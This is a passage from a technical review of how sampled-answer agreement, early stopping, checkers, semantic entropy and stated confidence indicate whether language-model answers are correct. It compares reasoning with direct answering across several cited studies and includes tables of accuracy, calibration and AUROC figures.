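Accuracy rose in 11 of the 14 combinations and fell in three. HMMT, another mathematics competition, has only 30 problems in this test, so the largest gain amounts to about four problems and the largest loss to about one.

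Filtering deliberately concentrates the vote, which helps if the discarded chains contain more errors and hurts if the most confident chains share a mistake. Fu, Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence in wrong answers and suggest keeping 90% of the chains as safer, though this usually changed accuracy very little. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that, with 128 chains per question, such methods barely changed the result of the vote unless they kept only the top tenth.

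Prefix consistency, the test of whether an answer survives a new ending to its chain, gives another basis for weighting.

### Stopping before all the votes are in

Finding the most likely answer takes fewer samples when the answers are more concentrated. Liu and colleagues simulated questions on which the top two answers together had 80% of the probability, with a limit of 200 samples. Their stopping rule used about 39 samples when the top answer led by 0.4 and 14 when it led by 0.8. When the lead was 0.2 or less, the rule usually returned no answer.

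On GSM8K, the same rule drew 22.3% fewer samples from Qwen2.5-7B than a fixed vote of eight, but it left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. The reduction includes those questions, so it isn't purely a gain in efficiency. Liu and colleagues also stress that their guarantees concern the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

Suppose sampling stops if the first three answers match. With the misleading chains, it stops on the wrong answer, 26, in about 33% of runs and on the correct answer, 18, in less than 2%. With direct answering, it stops on a wrong answer in about 6% of runs.

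But more sampling would not have helped, since a larger vote would almost always return 26 as well. Stopping early can, however, miss disagreement that would have served as a warning. If a system sends disputed questions to a person or a stronger model, it will never send one on which a shared error produced quick agreement.

Bahuguna tested a rule of this kind on GPQA-Diamond. The rule drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if at least three-quarters of them agreed; otherwise, it took a vote of 64 samples. It used an average of 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting with 64. Checking for agreement therefore reduced the number of samples but did not identify the questions on which voting does harm. Choosing the best sample size for each question would have raised accuracy by roughly another ten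 points.

Some rules save samples without changing the result. *EMS* (2026) describes one for groups of models that vote in turn, where voting stops once the runner-up can no longer catch up. For example, if 24 of 40 votes are in and the leader is ahead by 21 to 3, the remaining 16 votes can't change the winner. Out of 40 votes, the rule needs at least 21 even when they all agree, so it saves at most 19.

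The votes also have to come from separate chains. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines rules that prompt a model for its answer repeatedly during one chain and end the chain once the answer stops changing. In one example, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave a value before doing any real work on the problem and repeated it for nearly half the chain. Repeated answers from one chain depend on much of the same text, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent samples.

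### Selection by a checker

A checker is a program or model that examines the samples and selects one, for example by running tests on computer code. With a perfect checker, one right answer is enough. If each sample is right with probability $a$, the chance that $K$ samples include a right answer is

$$1 - (1-a)^K$$

With a perfect checker, the distribution of wrong answers does not matter. Eight misleading chains include the right answer 90% of the time, even though that answer would almost certainly lose a majority vote over many samples. Eight direct answers include it 98% of the time, because each one is more likely to be right. Reasoning therefore lowers a perfect checker's success rate on a question only if it makes right answers rarer.

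Selecting an answer with a checker can also take fewer samples than voting. According to theoretical comparisons reported in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between answers for voting, but only with the inverse of the gap for a checker. If the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, voting needs about a hundred times as many samples and a checker about ten times as many.

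Two experiments from earlier sections suggest that reasoning usually gives a checker a better chance of finding a right answer among the samples. In the Olmo 3 study, 16 answers to an algebra problem were more likely to include a right one with a chain of thought than without it. In the factual-recall study by Calderon and colleagues, a chain-of-thought prompt increased the number of questions that Gemma 3 sometimes got right.

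Real checkers make mistakes, and concentrated errors could make those mistakes more or less likely. A checker that compares only final answers has fewer different wrong answers to reject when the errors are alike. But a checker that is a language model similar to the one it checks may accept a common wrong answer for the same reason the other model produces it.

### Ways to restore variety

Adding variety is meant to spread out wrong answers more than right ones. Spreading out both does not help, as the divided chains showed. Raising the temperature is the simplest way to add variety, but it also makes individual answers less accurate, so majority voting needs enough samples to make up for the extra errors.

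A second method is to have the model solve the problem in different ways. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) combines ordinary chains of thought with solutions written as computer programs, and can stop sampling early when their answers agree. An arithmetic error in a chain of thought is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer as a bug in a program.

Suppose either kind of solution is right 60% of the time, and one being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong. If two wrong answers match 80% of the time, as they might between two similar chains, a pair that agrees is right 74% of the time. If changing the method lowers the match rate to 20%, that rises to 92%. The benefit would be smaller if the errors come from misreading the question, since both solutions could start from the same misreading.

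Changing the prompt between samples can remove some biases. If a model favors one position in a list of options, as GPT-4.1-mini may have done in Ding's shuffling test, rotating the options spreads the votes caused by that bias over all the answers. Errors that don't depend on the order would remain.

Rewording the question seems to leave many errors in place. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several versions with the same meaning. In 60% of the errors, the answers were at least 80% consistent across versions, and 77.7% of those errors were identical in every version. The second figure is high partly because it covers only errors that were already consistent. Together, the figures mean that about 47% of all the errors were identical in every version.

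Using different models may not solve the problem either. In the same study, the two models gave consistent wrong answers to the same questions 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

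## Tests of agreement and stated confidence as signs of correctness

An answer is more likely to be right when most samples agree on it, but sometimes only slightly. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples matched on hard science questions, the shared answer was wrong nearly half the time. Reasoning can make agreement a better or worse guide to correctness, depending partly on the baseline and the measure. Asking the model how sure it is and combining its reply with the level of agreement usually identifies errors better than drawing more samples.

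### Deciding when to trust an answer

A system that relies on agreement needs a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the system returns the most common answer when at least 80% of the samples agree on it. Otherwise it can decline to answer, draw more samples, or pass the question to a person or a more capable model. A higher threshold should mean fewer mistakes among the answers it returns, but also fewer answers.

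For agreement to be a sign of correctness, right answers need higher agreement than wrong ones, which is what ranking quality measures. A user who reads an agreement of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right also needs good calibration, which good ranking doesn't guarantee. If every right answer had an agreement of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, the ranking would be perfect, but an answer with an agreement of 0.8 would never be right.

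Ding simulated two of these uses with the answers the course participants had collected. Sampling only until the answers reached a consensus took 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with no loss of accuracy. Passing low-agreement questions from a cheaper model to a more expensive one worked less well. Accuracy peaked at 36%, compared with 34% for passing on random questions and 40% for giving every question to GPT-4.1-mini. The most expensive model, GPT-4.1, was right only 33% of the time, so the hard questions went to a model that was no better at answering them.

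### Semantic entropy and repeated errors

Counting matches is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, but two free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, calculated it in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 0.5.
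2. Use a language model to judge whether one answer implies another, and group two answers together if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

Suppose ten answers to a question about a capital city are all worded differently, but seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon. The entropy is 3.32 bits if each wording counts as a separate answer, and 0.88 bits if the answers are grouped by meaning. Two answers have the same meaning only if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "a city in France" belong in different groups because the second doesn't imply the first.

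The entropy is zero whenever a model gives the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Tan and colleagues tested how much this matters on two question sets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and fifteen sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. They tested several detectors on these errors and, separately, on errors that varied between samples. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is chance.

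| | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Most of the drop for semantic entropy follows from the definitions. A self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, and no right answer can have less. The error can at best tie with a right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half, so the result can't exceed 0.5. A value of 0.46 means that about 92% of the right answers also had an entropy of zero. Across four models and both datasets, the values ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. (Two were slightly above 0.5, which is possible if the ten samples used for the entropy were separate from the fifteen used to classify the errors.)

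The results from the other detectors, which don't compare samples, are more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that these detectors will do worse on them. They did worse anyway, so self-consistent errors are harder to recognize even by other methods.

Self-consistent errors also seem to persist as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. These therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

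A second model can catch some of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the AUROC was 0.83 with a probe on Qwen's own activations, 0.87 with a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's, and 0.88 with both.

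Different models share more of their errors on difficult multiple-choice questions. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Given how often each model chose each option, chance alone would produce about five matches. All four models were wrong on six questions, though the answer key may be wrong on some of these. On one of the six, every model chose D and the listed answer was B.

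### Wrong answers at high agreement

Ding's audit also shows how well a threshold of 0.8 works on GPQA-Diamond. Each data entry contains one participant's 50 answers to one question. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| | Majority answer right | Agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong at 0.8 or above | Wrong below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, plain prompt | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
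| GPT-4.1-mini, plain prompt | 52% | 59% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain-of-thought prompt | 58% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 48% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 reached the threshold most often, but its error rate fell the least when it did. Its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all entries and on 48% of those at or above the threshold. Many of these errors were repeatable. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 found high agreement among its samples even though at most 30% of them were correct.

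Chain-of-thought prompting made the threshold more useful for GPT-4.1-mini. The share of entries that reached it stayed the same, but the error rate among them fell from 39% to 28%. The error rate below the threshold hardly changed. If the prompt had corrected mistakes at random, the error rate would have fallen both above and below the threshold. This pattern fits the earlier suggestion that a chain of thought can replace a preference for an option's position with agreement on its content.

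The evidence that the chain-of-thought prompt made agreement a better sign of correctness is weaker than the evidence that it improved accuracy. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond, but Ding's main confidence interval for the change includes zero. On AIME, the correlation was 0.55 with the plain prompt and 0.58 with the chain-of-thought prompt. Error rates at high agreement also ranged from 36% to 43% across the three groups that used plain prompts with GPT-4.1-mini.

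The audit is also limited because its participants may have shared code and the model versions are unknown. Ding therefore repeated part of the experiment on 48 questions, using dated versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini and 20 samples per question. Average agreement was again higher for GPT-4.1 (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right 48% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the high agreement came from an unrecorded change of version. But the repeat was too small to show that agreement is a worse guide to correctness for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller model.

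A small test of the Claude models suggests that the problem isn't limited to one company's models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, at 0.94, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, as were 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Ding notes that these models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer, so reasoning doesn't prevent high-agreement errors.

### Whether reasoning improves the signal

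The results most favorable to reasoning come from *The Cost of Reasoning*, the study of vision-language models. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the calibration error of agreement among ten samples fell in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ranking quality, measured by the prediction rejection ratio, improved in 12 combinations and fell in the four that used Oxford-IIIT Pet. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

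| | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain | Calibration error, direct | Calibration error, chain | Rejection ratio, direct | Rejection ratio, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 56.0% | 54.1% | 0.227 | 0.217 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| MathVista | 64.1% | 73.6% | 0.242 | 0.135 | 0.345 | 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.5% | 48.0% | 0.528 | 0.336 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.2% | 76.8% | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.525 | 0.264 |

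Higher accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. On OK-VQA, the prompt made agreement better at ranking the four models' answers by correctness, even though all four models became less accurate. Agreement became worse at this on Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the prompt made three of the four models more accurate.

More likely, the direct answers agreed too much. If agreement exceeds accuracy at every level, average agreement equals accuracy plus calibration error. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, this puts Qwen3-VL-8B's average agreement at about 0.91 when it answers directly, although its majority answer was right only 38.5% of the time. With a chain of thought, the estimate falls to 0.82. It falls in 15 of the 16 combinations, which suggests that chain-of-thought prompting usually made these models' answers more varied. Li and colleagues inferred the opposite. These estimates are weaker evidence than a direct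 measurement because they would be too high if agreement was lower than accuracy in some range.

Greater variety helps only if it occurs mainly on the questions the model gets wrong. That seems to have happened on three of the datasets. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, estimated agreement also fell, but the ranking got worse, so the chains of thought must have reduced agreement on many right answers too.

In Althoubi's results for Qwen3, by contrast, agreement was a weaker sign of correctness with thinking on. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement was 0.918 with thinking on and 0.952 with it off. For the 32B model, it was 0.939 with thinking on and 0.956 with it off. On the other four benchmarks combined, the AUROC was about 0.06 lower with thinking on for both models.

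Combining benchmarks may exaggerate that gap. With thinking off, the 8B model was right 19% of the time on AIME and 76% of the time on MMLU-Pro, so agreement could score well just by being lower on AIME. With thinking on, the two accuracies were 72% and 83%, so telling the benchmarks apart would help less. On GPQA-Diamond alone, agreement scored about the same in both modes, 0.742 with thinking on and 0.735 with it off. On MMLU-Pro, there was still a clear gap, 0.723 with thinking on and 0.852 with it off.

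Lucky guesses also limit the AUROC on multiple-choice questions, and the limit changes with accuracy. Althoubi considers a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is $a$ and a guess is right with probability $c$, it knows the answer to a share $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the questions. No signal from the model can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

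$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, which means that it knew about 18% of the answers and that its AUROC couldn't exceed 0.735. Its actual AUROC was 0.605. For Qwen3-8B, thinking raised the limit from 0.838 to 0.902, but agreement was no better at ranking the answers.

### How measures and baselines produce conflicting results

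The choice of measure can explain part of the conflict. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Every sample is right on 70 of them, and every sample gives the same wrong answer on 10. On the other 20, the samples are wrong and scattered, with an agreement of 0.3. Reasoning then makes every sample right on 15 of those 20 and changes nothing else.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
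| Wrong among unanimous answers | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.16 | 0.115 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.67 |

With reasoning, errors at high agreement become less common and calibration improves, as in the studies of GPT-4.1-mini and the vision-language models. The AUROC falls, as it did for Qwen3, because reasoning has corrected the errors that were easiest to detect and a larger share of the remaining ones are unanimous. Althoubi's finding that wrong answers were more alike with thinking on fits this account. The answers after reasoning are still the better choice for someone who mainly wants fewer mistakes.

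This can't explain why ranking improved in the vision-language models, because the prediction rejection ratio also measures ranking. The baseline probably matters. Those models' direct answers were only a few tokens long, so the study compares no chain with a fairly short one, whereas Althoubi compares short chains with long ones.

The vision-language study also tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to write long chains. On MathVista, the rejection ratio of agreement was 0.345 with direct answering, 0.684 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.767 in the reasoning model. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the ratios were 0.107, 0.434 and 0.455. Most of the improvement on both datasets came with the chain-of-thought prompt. The benefit of longer reasoning seems to level off, although it didn't turn into a loss as it did in Qwen3.

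Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, found that agreement among GPT-OSS-20B's answers to mathematics, physics and psychology questions was a weaker sign of correctness with long reasoning than with short reasoning. But they compared the two at the same total number of tokens, so long reasoning had fewer samples. Fewer samples make agreement less precise, which could account for some of the difference.

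Agreement after reasoning is sometimes a worse sign of correctness than the probability of a single direct answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this probability had a higher rejection ratio than agreement on three of the four datasets. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, for example, the ratios were 0.710 for the probability and 0.264 for agreement. On the fourth dataset, MathVista, agreement had the higher ratio (0.684 against 0.432), and reasoning also made the answers more accurate.

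### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence needs only one chain and no access to token probabilities. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked out an answer, considered how confident it was, and chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all three measures (calibration error, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons.

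On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the two highest confidence ranges for more than 80% of the questions but was right on only 72% overall. A reasoning model from the same base was right on 73%, but its calibration error was 0.042 rather than 0.129, so better answers can't explain the improvement in calibration. Another reasoning model, GLM-Z1, was seven percentage points less accurate than its counterpart but still better calibrated.

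The ordinary models also reasoned step by step, so the study compares shorter chains with longer ones rather than direct answering with reasoning. The results may also contain a copying error, because the figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every dataset. Without the Qwen3 comparisons, the reasoning models did better in 27 of the remaining 30.

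Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration of reasoning models to habits such as considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Calibration in these models improved as the chain went on, and removing the habits from the chain made calibration worse. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when they saw examples of this kind of reasoning, so the content of the chain seems to matter as well as the training.

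Lacombe and colleagues (2025), however, found that longer thinking made models overconfident, and Althoubi cites a similar result by Mei and colleagues from the same year. A reasoning model could be better calibrated than an ordinary one and still become overconfident if it thinks for too long. That would reconcile these results with the steady improvement that Yoon and colleagues saw within chains, but only if the overconfidence begins after the point where a chain would normally end.

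Kumaran (2026) switched reasoning on and off in a 235-billion-parameter model and concluded that the model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. If that is right, stated confidence would have some of the same weakness as the probability of an answer after a chain of thought.

The researchers also asked each vision-language model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "yes". The calibration error of this probability fell with chain-of-thought prompting in 10 of 16 combinations. It rose for all four models on OK-VQA, where the prompt also made them less accurate.

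Ding compared agreement with stated confidence for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, a difference well within the margin of error. The model gave a readable confidence figure on only 39 of these questions and on only 3 of 50 AIME questions, so a system that relies on stated confidence has to check that the model provides it.

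### Combining the two signals

Agreement and stated confidence can complement each other because a model may repeat an answer while stating low confidence in it, or state high confidence in answers that change from sample to sample. Del and colleagues tested a simple combination of the two in three reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer, then averaged that figure with agreement.

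With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so many questions tie. Averaging agreement with stated confidence can break these ties. If both samples match on two questions, but the stated confidence is 0.95 on one and 0.60 on the other, the combined scores are 0.975 and 0.80. If the samples disagree on a third question and the chosen answer has a stated confidence of 0.95, its score is 0.725. The disagreement lowers the score as much as a drop of 0.50 in stated confidence would.

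The table gives the average AUROC in each subject area.

| | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, combining agreement and stated confidence from two samples worked better than using either signal alone from eight samples. The combination also did better on 14 of the 17 individual question sets. Of the other three, agreement among eight samples was slightly better on AIME and law, and stated confidence from eight samples was slightly better on GPQA-Diamond. AIME had only 60 questions, so its result is especially uncertain.

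The exact weighting of the two signals made little difference. Del and colleagues also found that the signals were less correlated with each other in mathematics, where combining them helped most. As the number of samples grew, the correlation rose and the benefit of combining the signals shrank.

The results of Tan and colleagues suggest one reason the combination works. On self-consistent errors, where agreement doesn't help, the model's judgment of its own answer still had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75. This signal is often weak, but it can separate some right and wrong answers with the same agreement score.

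Del and colleagues measured only ranking, so a combined score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. They also tested only reasoning models, so their results don't show whether the combination works as well for direct answers or short prompted chains.

### What to measure on one's own task

To set a threshold, a user needs questions from the actual task with known answers, and model answers sampled with the same model version, prompt and temperature as in the final system. The main figures to record are the share of questions whose answers reach the threshold and the error rate among those accepted answers. Comparing that error rate with the rate on all questions shows how much the threshold reduces errors. Estimating an error rate near 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 accepted answers.

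The test needs repeating after a change of model. Althoubi trained a combination of confidence signals on Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3. It ranked Olmo's answers nearly as well as a combination trained on Olmo (an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.870), but its calibration error was much higher (0.343 against 0.097). A confidence threshold that works for one model may therefore be far too lenient for another.

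To find out whether reasoning makes agreement or stated confidence a better sign of correctness, the user can run the same questions with and without a chain, making sure that the direct answers contain no reasoning. The comparison should include the error rate at the same share of accepted answers as well as ranking quality, which can fall when reasoning corrects the errors that were easiest to spot. On multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the options shows whether the samples agree on the content or only on a position. If the system passes difficult questions to another model, that model's accuracy on those questions matters more than its average accuracy.

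The error rate among unanimous answers is worth measuring separately, because raising the agreement threshold can't reduce it. If that rate is too high, the user can test whether stated confidence or a second model separates the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones.
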